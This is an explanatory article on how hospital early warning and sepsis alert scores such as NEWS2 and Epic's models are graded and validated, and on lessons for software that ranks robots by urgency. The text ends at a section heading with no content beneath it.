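# Hospital early warning scores and sepsis alerts: lessons for software that ranks robots by urgency

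## How a risk score becomes an alert, and how alerts are graded

An early warning score is a number that staff or software compute from a patient's measurements, such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. It should rise before the patient gets seriously worse. Hospitals use these scores because a ward holds more patients than its nurses and doctors can watch at once. The software scores every patient, and staff go first to those with the highest scores. Some scores are meant to detect deterioration from any cause, and others a single condition, often sepsis.

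Companies that run fleets of robots face a similar problem. A few people remotely help many robots working at the same time, and they need a way to decide which robot to attend to first, a task known as robot triage. Hospital researchers have spent years measuring how well ranking software works, and some of what they learned may apply to robots. Although the hospital figures are measured, conclusions about robots drawn from them are inferences by analogy.

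### Sepsis and the cost of delay

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Roughly 10 to 30% of the patients whom doctors first treat for it turn out to have no bacterial infection, so missed cases and false alarms both do harm.

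The guideline recommends giving antibiotics ideally within an hour of recognition when sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock (a dangerous failure of the circulation). When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, clinicians have up to three hours to investigate. Prescott and colleagues rate the evidence for these time limits as very low-certainty because most of it comes from observational studies, in which patients who wait longer may differ in other ways from those who don't. Two randomized trials found no drop in deaths from earlier treatment, but few of their patients were in shock and the groups' treatment times differed by well under three hours.

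Newer observational studies still suggest that long delays are harmful. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) followed 29,647 adults at 67 Michigan hospitals. After adjustment for severity of illness, 18.9% of patients who received timely antibiotics died within 30 days, compared with 21.0% of those whose antibiotics were delayed. Among patients with low blood pressure, the difference was under one percentage point and not statistically significant. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control* analysed 4,792 German intensive-care patients. Treatment within one hour did no better than treatment within three or six hours, but delays beyond six hours were associated with 41% higher odds of death. Treating patients several hours sooner therefore probably matters much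 more than treating them twenty minutes sooner, except perhaps in shock, where the guideline found the strongest link between delay and death.

### What a remote operator does

A remote operator watches the feeds from robots' cameras and other sensors on a screen, often far from the machines. Some operators drive the robot directly. In remote assistance, which Waymo uses for its driverless taxis, the human only gives advice, such as whether a lane is closed, and the robot stays in control of its movement. One person can serve many robots as long as most of them need no help at any moment. When many need help at once, a queue forms, and how urgent each case is depends on where the robot has stopped. A robot blocking the entrance to a fire station needs immediate help, ahead of one in an empty car park.

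### From measurement to outcome

A person or device takes measurements, and the warning tool's software turns them into a score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the software raises an alert. Someone then receives the alert and acts on it, which may or may not change the outcome. A failure at any of these steps can keep the tool from helping, even if the other steps work well.

The measurements a risk score needs are often missing. *Sepsis incidence, suspicion, prediction and mortality in emergency medical services* (Piedmont, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 110,419 German ambulance records, only 8.2% had the full set of vital signs and 17.8% had a temperature. A robot with a dirty camera or a dropped connection would presumably leave similar gaps in its data, and it might be the one that needs help.

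Scores also differ in which patients they flag. Piedmont and colleagues applied four common scores to the same 4,503 ambulance cases. The short bedside score qSOFA flagged 23.1% of the patients later diagnosed with sepsis in hospital, while NEWS2, a longer score used in England, flagged 73.1%. About a quarter of all cases triggered at least one of the four scores, and fewer than one in a hundred triggered all four.

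A tool can rank patients well and still put them on the wrong side of a decision threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would keep the patients in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the cut-off for advanced surgery.

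The alert then has to reach someone who can use it in time. Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it warns of, and an alert that arrives after a nurse has already called the doctor adds nothing. Staff who get too many false alerts tend to stop responding to them. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) write that, in their experience, too few alerts can also do damage because staff get no practice in responding. They give no measurements for this.

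An alert's accuracy doesn't show whether it helps patients, because even a prompt response may not change what happens to them. Prescott and colleagues describe several single-hospital studies in which ambulance crews warned the hospital that a patient with suspected sepsis was on the way. Three found faster treatment, but only one reported fewer deaths. Several studies of "code sepsis" teams, which gather at the bedside after a positive screen, found lower mortality or quicker antibiotics, while others found no difference. The guideline still suggests using such teams, based on low-certainty evidence.

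### Counting hits, misses and false alerts

Most grading of alerts comes down to a few ratios. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, and the number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case, which equals 1 divided by PPV. Prevalence, the share of all monitored cases that are in trouble, ties them together:

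PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose software monitors 1,000 patients or robots, and 2% of them are in trouble. That makes 20 true cases and 980 others. With a sensitivity of 80%, the tool flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. With a specificity of 90%, it also wrongly flags 10% of the 980, which adds 98 false alerts. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 14% are true. The 2% is realistic for hospitals, since Romero-Brufau and colleagues put serious deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 events per patient per day.

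Lowering the threshold catches more cases and raises more false alerts. If sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity drops to 80%, the same 1,000 cases look like this:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 2 |
| False alerts | 98 | 196 |
| PPV | 14% | 8% |
| Number needed to evaluate | about 7 | about 12 |

Finding two more patients meant 98 more false alerts. Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must handle and the time this takes. If each check took five minutes, the time spent on alerts would rise from nine and a half hours to almost eighteen.

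Real wards face the same tradeoff. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* calculated it for a 24-bed ward for older patients. Adding a rule that raised an alert whenever any single vital sign was extreme would catch about one more true event every ten days, but it would also raise roughly 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

The ambulance study's real results are slightly worse than those in the worked example. Among the 4,503 cases, 78 had sepsis. NEWS2 caught 57 of them with a specificity of 81.6%, and its PPV was 6.5%, or about 15 alerts for each sepsis case it caught. The 2026 guideline cites these figures as if they came from 221,429 records, but that is the number of insurance claims the researchers used to estimate how common sepsis was. The published margin of error on the sensitivity is also too narrow, at a little over one percentage point either way.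 With only 78 sepsis cases, it should be about ten points.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on the harm each kind of mistake does. Statistics alone can't determine where to set it. In their ovarian cancer example, performing advanced surgery when the estimated risk is 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. People running a robot fleet would similarly have to judge how many needless checks are worth making to find one stranded robot sooner, which requires knowing what a stranded robot costs.

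These ratios also depend on what counts as one case. Software that scores a patient every 15 minutes for five days produces 480 scores. Per-stay evaluation grades the tool once for the whole stay, usually on the highest score, while per-score evaluation grades each of the 480 against what happens in the next few hours. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of sepsis prediction typically grade per stay, on data from a set window before the sepsis began. Two tools with the same reported sensitivity may perform very differently if one was graded per stay and the other per score.

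### Why a good ranking can still swamp the staff

Papers and vendors most often quote AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example above has 20 × 980 = 19,600 possible pairs of a case and a non-case, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the tool scores the case higher.

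Prevalence plays no part in this. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show why with an equivalent formula. Set the threshold at the score of one true case and note the share of non-cases that score above it. Repeat for every true case, average the results and subtract the average from 1. Ten times as many healthy patients with the same spread of scores would leave the answer where it was. PPV, by contrast, moves a great deal. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were in trouble instead of 20, the tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and its PPV would be 47% instead of 14%. (In practice AUROC often does shift between hospitals, because the kinds of patients differ as well as the number of sick ones.)

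AUROC also does not measure workload. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two invented scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at a sensitivity of 85%, produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them true. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 70%, but it produces only six alerts a day, about one in three of them true. A ward with few staff might well prefer the second score.

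They conclude that AUROC can mislead when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that it misleads, arguing that AUROC measures ranking and does so correctly at any prevalence. The two groups differ little in practice, since both hold that no value of AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful". Some researchers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. McDermott and colleagues refute the common belief that this is generally better for rare events. It gives more weight to ranking errors among the highest scores, which may suit a team that can see only the top few patients, but it can also favor improvements for groups in which the event is more common. For a ward or a control room, the number of alerts per shift at the chosen threshold is still the figure to ask for.

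### Testing on new data

Each of these figures describes how a tool performed on one set of data. External validation tests the tool on data from places or times other than those it was built on, ideally by people who did not build it. Internal validation is an easier test because it uses data from the same population as the original. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues for repeated tests across many locations and over time, even after a good external result, because success in one hospital doesn't prove that a tool will succeed in another.

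A silent trial comes closer to real use by running the tool on live data. Staff don't see its output, so it can't affect anyone's care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found wide variation in how these trials are run and which measures they use.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) cites as a warning the poor external results of a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic, and reports a silent trial of a different model. That model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data, but on new patients it was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. The team suspected that the new patients were younger, or that more of the blocked kidneys were on the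 right side, but correcting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC recovered to 0.85. The threshold was still off, though. At the cut-off the team had set for 90% sensitivity, the model flagged about two thirds of the kidneys that needed no surgery.

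## Ward deterioration scores: NEWS2 and the Epic Deterioration Index

NEWS2, which caught most of the sepsis cases in the German ambulance records, is the second version of the National Early Warning Score. British hospitals use it to notice adults who are getting worse for any reason, not only sepsis. A nurse can work it out on paper. The Epic Deterioration Index does a similar job in many American hospitals, but it runs inside Epic's electronic records software, and Epic keeps its documentation behind a customer login.

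### From seven readings to a response

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is the official manual for the score. Staff take six measurements and note whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and extra oxygen adds 2, so the total ranges from 0 to 20.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
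|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (standard scale) | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responding only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
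| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with a chest infection breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), and her oxygen saturation is 94% (1) without extra oxygen (0). Her systolic blood pressure is 108 (1), her pulse is 104 (1) and her temperature is 38.4°C (1). She is alert (0). None of these readings is extreme, but the points add up to 6.

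The manual links each level to a minimum frequency of monitoring and a type of responder:

| Score | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 points for any one measurement | Hourly | The ward's medical team reviews the patient urgently |
| 5–6 | Hourly | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
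| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer |

With a score of 6, the woman needs an urgent assessment and hourly checks. Suppose a nurse then gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 96%. She loses the point for low saturation but gains 2 for the oxygen, so her total rises to 7 and the emergency team should come. The College added those 2 points because patients who need oxygen to keep their saturation up are at greater risk.

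A patient can have one extreme reading, which scores 3, and still have a low total, such as a pulse of 135 with everything else normal. The first version of NEWS, from 2012, gave a 3 on any one reading the same weight as a total of 5. The College downgraded it in 2017 because an analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care for every such 3, rather than only for totals of 5 or more, would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. A doctor must still see these patients urgently. Relying on extreme readings alone would be worse, since a patient on oxygen with five moderately abnormal readings can reach a total of 12 without scoring 3 on any of them.

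The manual tells staff to escalate whenever they are worried about a patient, whatever the score. It says not to use NEWS2 for children under 16 or during pregnancy, when normal readings differ, and to use it with caution for patients with spinal cord injuries.

### How the College built and tested the score

Before 2012, British hospitals used many different scores, and staff who changed hospitals could misread an unfamiliar one. The College's working group cared more about getting everyone to use the same score than about perfecting the points. It chose measurements that nurses already took and adjusted the points partly according to its members' clinical opinion. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviews 34 papers that introduced a new score and lists NEWS as one of only three based on expert consensus.

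Members of the working group then compared NEWS with 33 existing scores, using 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 admissions to one hospital. They tested how well each score predicted cardiac arrest, unexpected admission to intensive care or death within 24 hours. NEWS ranked patients better than all 33 other scores and needed the fewest alerts for each event it predicted. The group had also used the same database to help set the points in NEWS, so this wasn't an external validation.

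Other researchers have since tested NEWS widely. Gerry and colleagues found 40 papers up to June 2019 that validated it on patient data. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a 2025 review, cites a study of 28 US hospitals in which NEWS was the most efficient of five simple scores.

Much of the testing was poor. Gerry and colleagues examined 95 studies of early warning scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. Their main complaints were:

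- **Too few events.** A quarter of the external validations included fewer than 35 patients who had the outcome. Guidance asks for at least 100.
- **Missing data.** The commonest approach was to throw out incomplete records, which can leave an unrepresentative group of patients.
- **One score per patient.** About two thirds of the validations used a single set of observations, usually the first, although wards recalculate the score every few hours.
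- **Distant outcomes.** Many studies counted any death during the hospital stay. The reviewers recommend a window of a few days at most, in which deterioration is reasonably predictable.
- **Little checking of calibration.** Only about one in six validations compared predicted risks with how often events really happened.

These faults in the studies make the published accuracy figures for NEWS less trustworthy, but they don't show that it ranks patients badly. Another problem is that if staff treat a high-scoring patient promptly and she recovers, her score goes into the data as a false alarm, which better statistics can't easily fix. The College's group recognized that it is hard to judge a score separately from the response to it.

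### The dispute over the oxygen scale

Some patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a few other conditions retain carbon dioxide. Too much oxygen can make this dangerously worse, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% instead of the usual 96% or more. If such a patient is on oxygen and has a saturation of 90%, which is on target, the standard scale still gives 3 points for saturation and 2 for being on oxygen, a total of 5 before the other vital signs are scored.

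Critics of the original NEWS worried that staff would turn up the oxygen to bring the score down. Hospital audits had linked high-flow oxygen to more deaths than carefully adjusted oxygen in patients with COPD flare-ups. NEWS2 therefore has a second saturation scale for these patients. On this scale, a saturation of 88–92% scores 0, and 93% or more while on oxygen adds points because it is too high. The patient at 90% now scores 2 instead of 5.

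But that patient may be just as ill as before. The College acknowledged that a score of 5 was defensible for someone at such high risk, since it would at least bring a doctor quickly. It changed the scale because staff had no way to reset the score once the doctor had confirmed the lower target. However, if staff use the new scale for someone who doesn't retain carbon dioxide, a saturation of 88% on ordinary air scores 0 when it should score 3. The College therefore restricts the scale to patients in whom a blood test has confirmed carbon dioxide retention, and requires a competent clinician to record the decision.

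*Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that compared the two versions and found no evidence that NEWS2 is better. NEWS2's second oxygen saturation scale could still have prevented harm from excess oxygen, which a comparison of predictive accuracy wouldn't measure.

### NEWS on working wards

*Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) examined 264 unplanned transfers from ordinary wards to intensive or intermediate care at a 200-bed Norwegian hospital in 2019. The highest NEWS in the 24 hours before transfer was at least 5 in 62% of cases and at least 7 in 46%.

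The misses were concentrated in certain illnesses. NEWS reached 5 in 34 of 41 sepsis cases and 64 of 75 cases of respiratory failure, but in only 6 of 19 cases of internal bleeding and 2 of 15 cases of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart). NEWS gives no points for chest pain. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, a 2026 study of an alternative model, notes that NEWS also omits blood tests, age and frailty.

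Even the 62% probably overstates how much NEWS helped. Many of the flagged patients had scored 5 or more for days, so their score gave staff no new reason to act. The score had recently crossed 5 in at most 31% of the transfers, and that figure includes patients with no earlier score for comparison.

Over a later year, the hospital's staff recorded 105,554 scores, of which 12,212 were 5 or higher. Torvik and colleagues calculate that following the rules would mean more than 12,000 urgent evaluations to identify fewer than 200 transfers, or roughly 75 evaluations per transfer. This figure is pessimistic because one patient with a persistently high score is counted many times, and some evaluations may have led to treatment that made a transfer unnecessary. The workload would also have been very uneven, since 25% of scores were 5 or higher on the ward for lung disease, cancer and blood disorders,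 compared with 4% on the orthopedic and ear, nose and throat ward.

The College's manual gives hospitals little help in planning for this workload, because its two estimates of how often scores of 5 or more occur differ widely. One is about 5% of patients in an admissions area, and the other is about 20% of observation sets. The 5% seems to come from a graph of how often each individual score occurs, so it may cover only scores of exactly 5. The Norwegian share was 12%.

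### Do patients do better?

Scott and colleagues searched for every study that compared care with and without NEWS or NEWS2. They found 20 and could combine the results on deaths from 11. The odds of dying were 21% lower with the score, but when they excluded results available only as conference abstracts, the reduction fell to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit came entirely from before-and-after studies without a control group, many of which compared different times of year. Deaths did not differ in the one randomized trial, which was done in Belgium.

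The largest study, which covered 13 million hospital patients in the UK, also found no difference in mortality. However, its comparison hospitals were using other warning scores, so it didn't test whether NEWS is better than having no score.

Deaths fell more in studies that introduced NEWS alongside other changes, often fixed rules for calling a rapid response team, than in studies of the score alone. Scott and colleagues suggest that the score may detect deterioration well enough but that staff fail to follow the escalation rules. They cite research in which fear, hierarchy and low confidence held staff back. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison between the two groups of studies relies on the same weak evidence.

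Duke University's hospitals introduced an alert that staff didn't act on. In *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert*, Bedoya, Clement and colleagues (2019) studied an academic hospital and a community hospital, comparing the year from March 2014, before the hospitals introduced NEWS, with the year from August 2015, after they introduced it. When the score of a patient outside intensive care reached 7, the records software alerted that patient's nurse. Duke had trained the nurses with online modules and live demonstrations, and held regular meetings to reinforce the right response.

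The software raised 175,357 alerts. Only 2.2% of those at the academic hospital and 7.4% of those at the community hospital came within 12 hours of a death or a transfer to intensive care. Nurses generally ignored the alerts. Among the 85,322 patients in the two periods, the combined rate of death and intensive care transfer, after adjustment, was 6% lower in the second period at the academic hospital and 10% lower at the community hospital. Neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error ran from a reduction of about a fifth to an increase of 5%, so a modest benefit is possible.

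Grading the alerts over 12 hours was a somewhat harsh test, because the College had tested the score over 24 hours. Still, a nurse who finds one real emergency in 45 alerts has good reason to lose interest. The alert also went only to the nurse, whereas the College's chart calls for a critical care team when a patient's score reaches 7. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a poor alert from the effect of a weak response.

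A hospital in Taiwan had better results with an electronic version. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* reports that the combined rate of resuscitations, unexpected intensive care transfers and deaths fell from 6.06% to 5.51% of hospital stays. The baseline ran from October to February and the later periods from March to December, so the season may explain part of the drop.

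### Epic's private index

The Epic Deterioration Index predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Epic trained it on data from a few hospitals and offers it to the many others that use its records software. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven outside studies of the index, covering 542,983 hospital stays, and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.80 in Epic's own figures. The index therefore ranked patients about as well as Epic had reported. Epic's first sepsis model did worse than reported, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.76 to 0.83.

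The individual results behind the average ranged from 0.63, in a small group of COVID-19 patients, to 0.85. Even among seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to start with a silent trial. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that some current ones allow local customization.

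The Yale data come from *Early Warning Scores with and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), which compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays. It tested how well each one predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. eCART, a commercial machine-learning score, did best, with an AUROC of 0.90. NEWS2, the original NEWS and the proprietary Rothman Index all had AUROCs of about 0.83, ahead of the Epic index at 0.81. MEWS, an older points score, was last at 0.76.

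The researchers also set each score's threshold to catch the same share of cases as a NEWS of 5. At that setting, the Epic index caught half of the cases, and about 6% of its alerts were true, against 17% for eCART. With a higher threshold, 14% of the Epic index's alerts were true, but it caught only 24% of cases. Edelson and Churpek helped to invent eCART, so people with no stake in it should confirm its lead. They had less reason to favor NEWS2, which a nurse can add up by hand, but it still ranked patients slightly better than the Epic index.

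A score that ranks patients with only moderate accuracy can still be useful if staff respond well. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied four general medicine units at Stanford's hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). When a patient's Epic index crossed a threshold, an alert prompted the nurse and the physician to assess the patient together and agree on a plan.

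The study compared patients whose scores fell just above the threshold with patients just below it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Patients weren't randomized, but the two groups should be about equally sick, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the response. Of 9,938 patients admitted, 963 were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. For patients at the threshold, the risk of needing a rapid response team, an intensive care transfer or resuscitation was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

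That is a large effect, but the margin of error runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest, who were well above it. Rapid response calls count as a bad outcome here, and a joint bedside review could replace some of those calls without changing how the patient fares. This is still better evidence than most before-and-after studies provide, and it came from an index that ranked patients no better than NEWS at Yale. The contrast with Duke suggests that who receives an alert, and what they must do next, can matter more than a few hundredths of AUROC. But the two hospitals differed in many other ways, and nobody has compared the two responses using the same score. Randomized trials of other warning systems give stronger evidence on whether alerts help.

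### Is a public score easier to check and correct?

A common argument for NEWS2 is that anyone can see how it works. If someone wants to know why a patient scored 6, the reason is on the chart. This openness also makes the score easier to improve. Bedoya and colleagues recalculated the weights in NEWS from Duke's own data and got better predictions. Plummer, Cong and colleagues published a plan to refine the score in Newcastle, *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2* (2025), and didn't need a vendor's formula to do it.

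The argument is weaker for measuring accuracy. A hospital can compare the Epic index's scores with what happened to its patients without knowing how the software produced them, as the studies in Patel and colleagues' review did. But it can't easily find out why the index does well in one hospital and badly in another. It can move the threshold or use whatever local tuning Epic provides. The buyer of a private urgency score for robots would presumably be in the same position.

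A complicated model can still be public if its developers publish the whole formula, but many don't. Gerry and colleagues found that only 9 of 23 scores built with prediction models came with a complete equation, and most of those papers were academic work. Simple scores can overlook serious illness, as the missed heart attacks and internal bleeding in Norway suggest. But more complex scores weren't consistently better in the Yale comparison, where one machine-learning score comfortably beat NEWS2 and Epic's index did worse than NEWS2.

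Correcting a score that a whole country uses can also be slow. The rule on single extreme readings stood for five years. The College scheduled its next review for 2022, but England's health service still required NEWS2 in January 2026. The College also insists that hospitals keep the points and thresholds unchanged when they build the score into software, so that it means the same thing everywhere to staff who change jobs. A lung ward where a quarter of all scores are 5 or more might want a higher threshold, but would have to depart from the national standard to set one.

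## The first Epic Sepsis Model: missed cases, alert volume and the dispute over them

Besides its deterioration index, Epic offers hospitals a model for sepsis alone. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of this Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had tested it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it and found that it missed two thirds of cases and that most of its alerts were false. Epic objected to the researchers' alert threshold and definition of sepsis. A randomized study at another hospital found that the model's alerts could still speed up treatment.

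### How the model works and how it spread

The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of sepsis = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an input, such as the patient's pulse, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from past patients. "Penalized" means the estimation method pulls the weights towards zero, so the model relies less on coincidences in the data. In Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's Emily Barey said the model has 50 inputs. They include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders.

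Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The score is the estimated percentage chance of sepsis, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. Most hospitals in the published tests recalculated it every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, and Epic recommended one from 5 to 8.

A health system in Colorado licensed the model in 2017. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The Michigan researchers described their 2021 study as the first independent validation. Tarabichi (2021), a lung specialist who had tested the model in Cleveland, noted in the talk *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* that over 100 institutions were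 using it and asked, "but where was the data?"

The model was easy to adopt because it came with records software that hospitals already had. The Michigan researchers blamed this convenience, together with loose federal regulation, for the model's spread. Payments may also have contributed. Mind Matters (2021) cites an investigation in which the health news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms.

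### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system. The health system had licensed the sepsis model, but Singh could find no independent test of it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh and colleagues therefore examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They evaluated the model once per stay and counted only scores from before any sepsis began.

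Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Specificity was 83%. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

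Of the patients the model did not flag, 95% did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% among all patients. Without the score, a doctor could have put any patient's chance of sepsis at 6.6%. An alert raised that chance to 12.1%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to 5.4%.

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis if they checked each patient only once. Singh gives the same figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation reports 15, which doesn't fit the table. If staff rechecked a patient every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case. Both calculations use the same model and patients, so a hospital's choice of when to repeat an alert can change the workload more than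 tenfold.

### The 183 patients

Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model flagged, 183 did not receive timely antibiotics, which Singh's team defined as antibiotics given before the sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. These are the patients whom an alert could most plausibly have helped, and both sides of the dispute have quoted the figure.

Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. But 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis patients, including the many whom clinicians treated promptly. The share of late-treated patients whom the model caught is higher, and the published figures allow a rough estimate:

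- The model flagged 843 sepsis patients. Clinicians treated 660 of them in time and 183 late or not at all.
- It missed 1,709. Clinicians treated about 60% of them in time, which leaves roughly 680 whom they did not.
- Clinicians therefore failed to treat about 870 patients in time, and the model flagged 183 of these, or 21%.

Epic told Jercich that, in real use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair reading, but finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each patient. A late antibiotic also does not mean that nobody had noticed the illness, since a doctor may have suspected sepsis and waited for test results. Clinicians treated about two thirds of the sepsis patients in time, twice the share that the model flagged.

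### Was the threshold too low?

Epic objected mainly that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, whereas ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Fierce Healthcare notes that Michigan's hospital had adopted the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

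Changing the alert threshold doesn't improve how the model ranks patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it can't flag anyone whom a lower one missed, so the model would still have caught at most a third of the cases.

Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, measured this tradeoff in 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals, of which 1,663 involved sepsis. The PPVs below follow from their results:

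| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 53% | 5% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% | 6% |
| 8 | 85% | 73% | 8% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% | 10% |

The sensitivities are far higher than Michigan's because Schertz and colleagues counted any score during the stay, even after treatment had started. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 increased the PPV only from about 5% to 10%.

The same study compared the model with older rules, including SIRS, a checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count. At a threshold of 8, the model balanced sensitivity and specificity better than SIRS, which wrongly flagged 58% of the patients without sepsis. This supports Barey's claim that the model raises fewer alerts than SIRS. But SIRS flagged patients sooner. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that the study had confirmed the model's accuracy, and that alerts would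 naturally come later at a threshold several points higher than most customers used.

Epic objected in 2021 that a threshold of 6 was too low for ward staff, and in 2023 that the tested threshold was too high for timely alerts. Both effects are real, and together they suggest that the first model had no setting at which its alerts were both early and mostly correct.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial on the Michigan study, called for external validation of proprietary models before hospitals adopt them widely.

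### What counted as sepsis

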